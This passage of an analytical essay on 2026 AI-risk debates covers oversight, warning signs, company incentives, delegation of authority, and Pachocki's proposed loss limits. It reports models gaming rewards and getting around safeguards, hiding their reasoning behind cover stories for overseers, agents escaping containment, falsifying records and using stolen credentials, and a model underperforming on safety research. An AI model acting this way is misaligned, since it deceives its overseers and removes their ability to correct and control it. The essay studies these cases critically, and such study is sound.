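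Christiano wants to pause progress in frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready for more. He is unusually worried that if a company builds a very powerful system and delays using it, someone could steal the system or the methods for building it and go ahead without waiting. A delay therefore can't do much good until security is in place. This is an argument for the kind of work that Anthropic did during its six weeks, and for starting it earlier.

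### What employees told Axios

On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on debates inside the two leading companies. More than two dozen sources said that unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that anyone could release them safely. Some wanted to keep the best models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

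The sources gave two technical reasons. Models that learn through rewards get better at collecting them dishonestly, including by getting around safeguards. The most advanced models also reportedly hide their reasoning, or write a "cover story" that satisfies the people reading it. A cover story would be worse than the decline OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra, because an overseer who reads a false account may not realize that anything is missing, as they would if they found a gap in the reasoning.

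All of these sources were anonymous, and Mills does not say how many supported each claim. Two dozen people are a small part of two large workforces, and those who are worried have more reason to talk to a journalist. Mills also does not describe any of the tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether "impossible to contain" refers to a sealed computer or a badly configured one. But OpenAI had already published evidence that its models' reasoning was becoming harder to monitor, and had reportedly shelved a model for exceeding its instructions. The report is therefore stronger evidence of serious disagreement inside the companies than of models being as uncontrollable as the sources fear.

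Mills prints replies from both companies, neither of which denied the account. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold models back even to its own disadvantage. The July attack, in which most of the agents ran on a model never meant for release, supports Anthropic's point about internal models.

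### How divided researchers are

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio and colleagues published in February, is the nearest thing to an official consensus. They judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control in the severe sense, but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. They also found that experts disagreed greatly about how likely it was. The Hugging Face attack five months later would not have met their definition, because people regained control within days, but it showed improvement in the areas they were watching.

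In "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. About 68 per cent thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Many researchers therefore hold both views, and quoting only one figure can make the field look either confident or frightened.

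In a smaller survey of 111 experts, Severin Field (2025) found two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. About 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the usual name for Omohundro's argument that some means are useful for very different goals. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This might be because understanding the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry are more likely to read about them.

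Both surveys predate the agents of 2026, so neither shows what researchers believe now. Some have changed their minds. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #194* that many forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's November assessment, and that Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline scenario now has an intelligence explosion in 2027. Mowshowitz takes the danger seriously but thinks people have revised their forecasts too far.

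### Whether oversight can keep up

Amodei's position and that of Narayanan and Kapoor both depend on better supervision. Amodei's requires researchers to learn to understand and align the models. Narayanan and Kapoor's requires less, because limiting a system's permissions works even if nobody understands the system, as long as it can't get around the limits.

Pachocki expects that, as loss falls further, the main ways of auditing alignment will become less effective and models will become more aware that they are being tested or trained. Engels and colleagues found that oversight in simple games often failed when the overseer was much weaker than the system. But Anthropic's agents found effective remedies for ten known faults within days, and that kind of help should grow with capability, though it may grow unevenly. Mowshowitz mentions a finding that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety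 research tasks. If later models share this weakness, AI will speed up the building of new systems more than the work of controlling them.

Permissions and barriers have a mixed record too. In 2026, agents repeatedly escaped from environments meant to contain them, but many of those environments had ordinary faults that their owners could have fixed. The 18,000 security issues that Anthropic fixed show how quickly a company can improve when it tries, and also how much it had left undone. Nobody can say how much safer the company became without knowing how serious those issues were.

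So far, the evidence fits Amodei's position better than the other two. Oversight has improved in several places, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that research on present systems is useless, but nothing suggests that it automatically improves as fast as capabilities do. This evidence comes from systems that people could still stop. No experiment on present models can settle Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, because it is about systems that people could not stop.

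### Whether warnings come early enough

Anyone who expects to learn from mistakes needs the first ones to be small. The events of 2026 were encouraging in this respect, because the agents revealed a dangerous tendency long before they could do irreparable harm. A system that hid its aims until people could no longer stop it would have given no such warning. The July agents falsified some of their records, but they also wrote openly in their reasoning that their actions might be unauthorised.

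Narayanan and Kapoor expect warnings to come from faults that organisations discover as they gradually trust a system with more important work. The July agents' attack on another company was less encouraging on this point, because it happened during a test, before anyone had decided to trust them with anything. Slow adoption protects people from a system that needs their permission to gain access, but these agents found credentials on the internet and used them.

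Warnings also help only if people act on them. OpenAI's staff saw the message board in May and let the tests continue. Christiano doubts that the companies' risk assessment is mature enough for them to notice when things begin to go wrong, or to respond properly. OpenAI's faster alerts and rule for stopping are welcome, but it introduced them only after the attack.

A forecast can also be reasonable and still not come true. Amodei's botnet warning, made in September 2026, covers March to September 2027, and Christiano's one-year estimate runs until late 2027. Mowshowitz predicts that if 2027 is uneventful, some people will call all such warnings discredited. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe within the year a one-in-three chance, another gives it one in a hundred, and an observer trusts them equally. After a quiet year, the observer's trust in the first forecaster should fall only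 modestly, to about 40 per cent, with the other 60 per cent in the second. If the catastrophe happened, her trust in the first should rise to about 97 per cent.

### Whether to discount the companies' warnings

AI companies profit when people believe their products are powerful. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his first essay. Alberto notes that some readers took the essay for marketing, while others thought it was far too weak. Established companies may also welcome rules that they already meet but that would be expensive for new competitors.

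Parts of the record are hard to explain this way. Delaying a model costs money, and Amodei opposes letting federal law replace stronger state laws or shield compliant companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation only for protection would probably ask for both. Anthropic's prospectus also listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risks to investors, but this is weaker evidence of sincerity than it sounds, because companies have legal reasons to disclose any risk they can think of.

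Commercial interest shows more clearly in the size of the commitments. Amodei recommends that the industry wait 60 to 90 days, but has adopted a wait of 14 days at Anthropic, which he says may grow. The difference is consistent with a sincere belief in the longer period, because a company that waits loses ground only if its rivals don't wait too. It also shows that the public can expect little from voluntary action.

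Those who play down the danger or propose other remedies have interests too. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. If Alberto is right that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier, Zuckerberg's proposal to spend computing power on customers instead of self-improvement would restrain Meta's strongest rivals most. Because people on all sides have interests at stake, the best evidence is what others can check. Hugging Face discovered the attack without OpenAI's help, and independent programs verified the Riemann proof. But the evidence for what the unreleased models can do still comes mostly from the companies and their anonymous employees.

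### How much authority to hand over

Even if an AI system does exactly what people want, they still have to decide how much authority to give it. Wang wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to Business Standard, he and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, were among the rivals who criticised Anthropic as too willing to let AI systems exercise authority that should stay with people.

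Amodei called the allegation "absurd" on 25 November and said that giving AI the power to govern would be a terrible idea. He distinguished this from letting AI do particular tasks with little supervision, such as driving, discovering drugs or writing software, where more autonomy could save time and lives. He would restrict autonomy in building more capable AI, in alignment research, and in uses that could suddenly put many people out of work. He also accused his rivals of praising human control while selling products that automate more and more work.

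The distinction is useful, but a series of reasonable delegations can cross the line it draws without anyone deciding to. A finance ministry might use an AI system to forecast revenue, then to draft the budget, then to check other departments' objections to the draft. The minister would still sign the budget. But if the system had been right more often than her staff for ten years, she would have little basis for overruling it, and perhaps no staff left who could write an alternative. Bainbridge saw the same difficulty in process plants.

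In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz finds the critics' position incomplete, writing that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." He argues that once superintelligence exists, there will be strong pressure to let it decide, and that every known way of resisting that pressure has serious drawbacks. He had judged in *AI #196* that Anthropic has no plan for this, rather than a plan to hand over power. He concludes that people who can't say what they would do even with an aligned superintelligence should not be trying to build one. This second argument against building superintelligence would hold even if alignment turned out to be easy.

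On 23 November, António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, warned that AI was driving a vast transfer of power from states to a small number of companies and individuals. He asked governments to develop within a year a common framework for managing the risks, with independent oversight of advanced models.

### Pachocki's limits as a rule

Of the proposals for slowing down, Pachocki's comes closest to a speed limit that companies could all read off the same instrument. He wants developers to agree on levels of pretraining loss, combined with other measurements, that they will not pass until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Each limit would come with a concrete milestone for lifting it, and a new limit would follow. It differs from Anthropic's waiting period in most respects:

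| | Pachocki's common limits | Amodei's waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Loss and other measurements reach an agreed level | A company finishes training a model that advances the frontier |
| What lifts it | A milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to reading chains of thought | Time: 14 days at Anthropic, 60 to 90 in the proposed law |
| Who checks | He names nobody | Evaluators who work inside the company |
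| What it misses | Progress after pretraining, unless the other measurements catch it | Models that are still hard to supervise when the time is up |

One advantage of the trigger is that developers can forecast loss before training and measure it during training, so they could stop a run before it crosses the threshold. A rule based on dangerous abilities usually applies only after a model has them and someone has found them. Pachocki's rule would also apply equally whether people or AI designed the model, which matters if AI takes over more of the research.

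But OpenAI's models improved enormously between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while their loss barely changed, so a limit on loss alone would have allowed all of that improvement. Some of the agents in the July attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose base model has a loss of about 0.82. Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.7, so a limit near that range would not have applied to Sol. The "other measurements" would have to account for such cases, but he does not specify them.

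A limit would also change companies' incentives. Until now they have had good reason to make their loss as low as possible, but a company close to the limit would benefit from a higher one. It could raise its loss by splitting text into longer tokens or by training on less material of the kind in the test, without making the model less capable in general. Using common test data and measuring error per byte would prevent the first method but not the second, so inspectors would need to see the training data as well as the final figure.

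The condition for lifting the limit is even harder to write. Suppose the companies agree to continue once a new monitor misses fewer than 1 per cent of sabotage attempts. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need to run about 300 attempts and have the monitor catch them all. That number is manageable, but the attempts would have to resemble what a more capable model might try, and the testers might not think of it. If the companies that want to continue also choose the attempts, they will be tempted to choose easy ones.

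Embedded evaluators could check both the trigger and the milestone. OpenAI has agreed to admit some, but the current terms let it withhold material for commercial reasons. A common limit would achieve little if any company could withhold its training data from the people verifying compliance. The limit would also bind only the companies that sign. Pachocki proposes it for developers in general, but neither the US nor the Chinese government had agreed to any such limit by early December.
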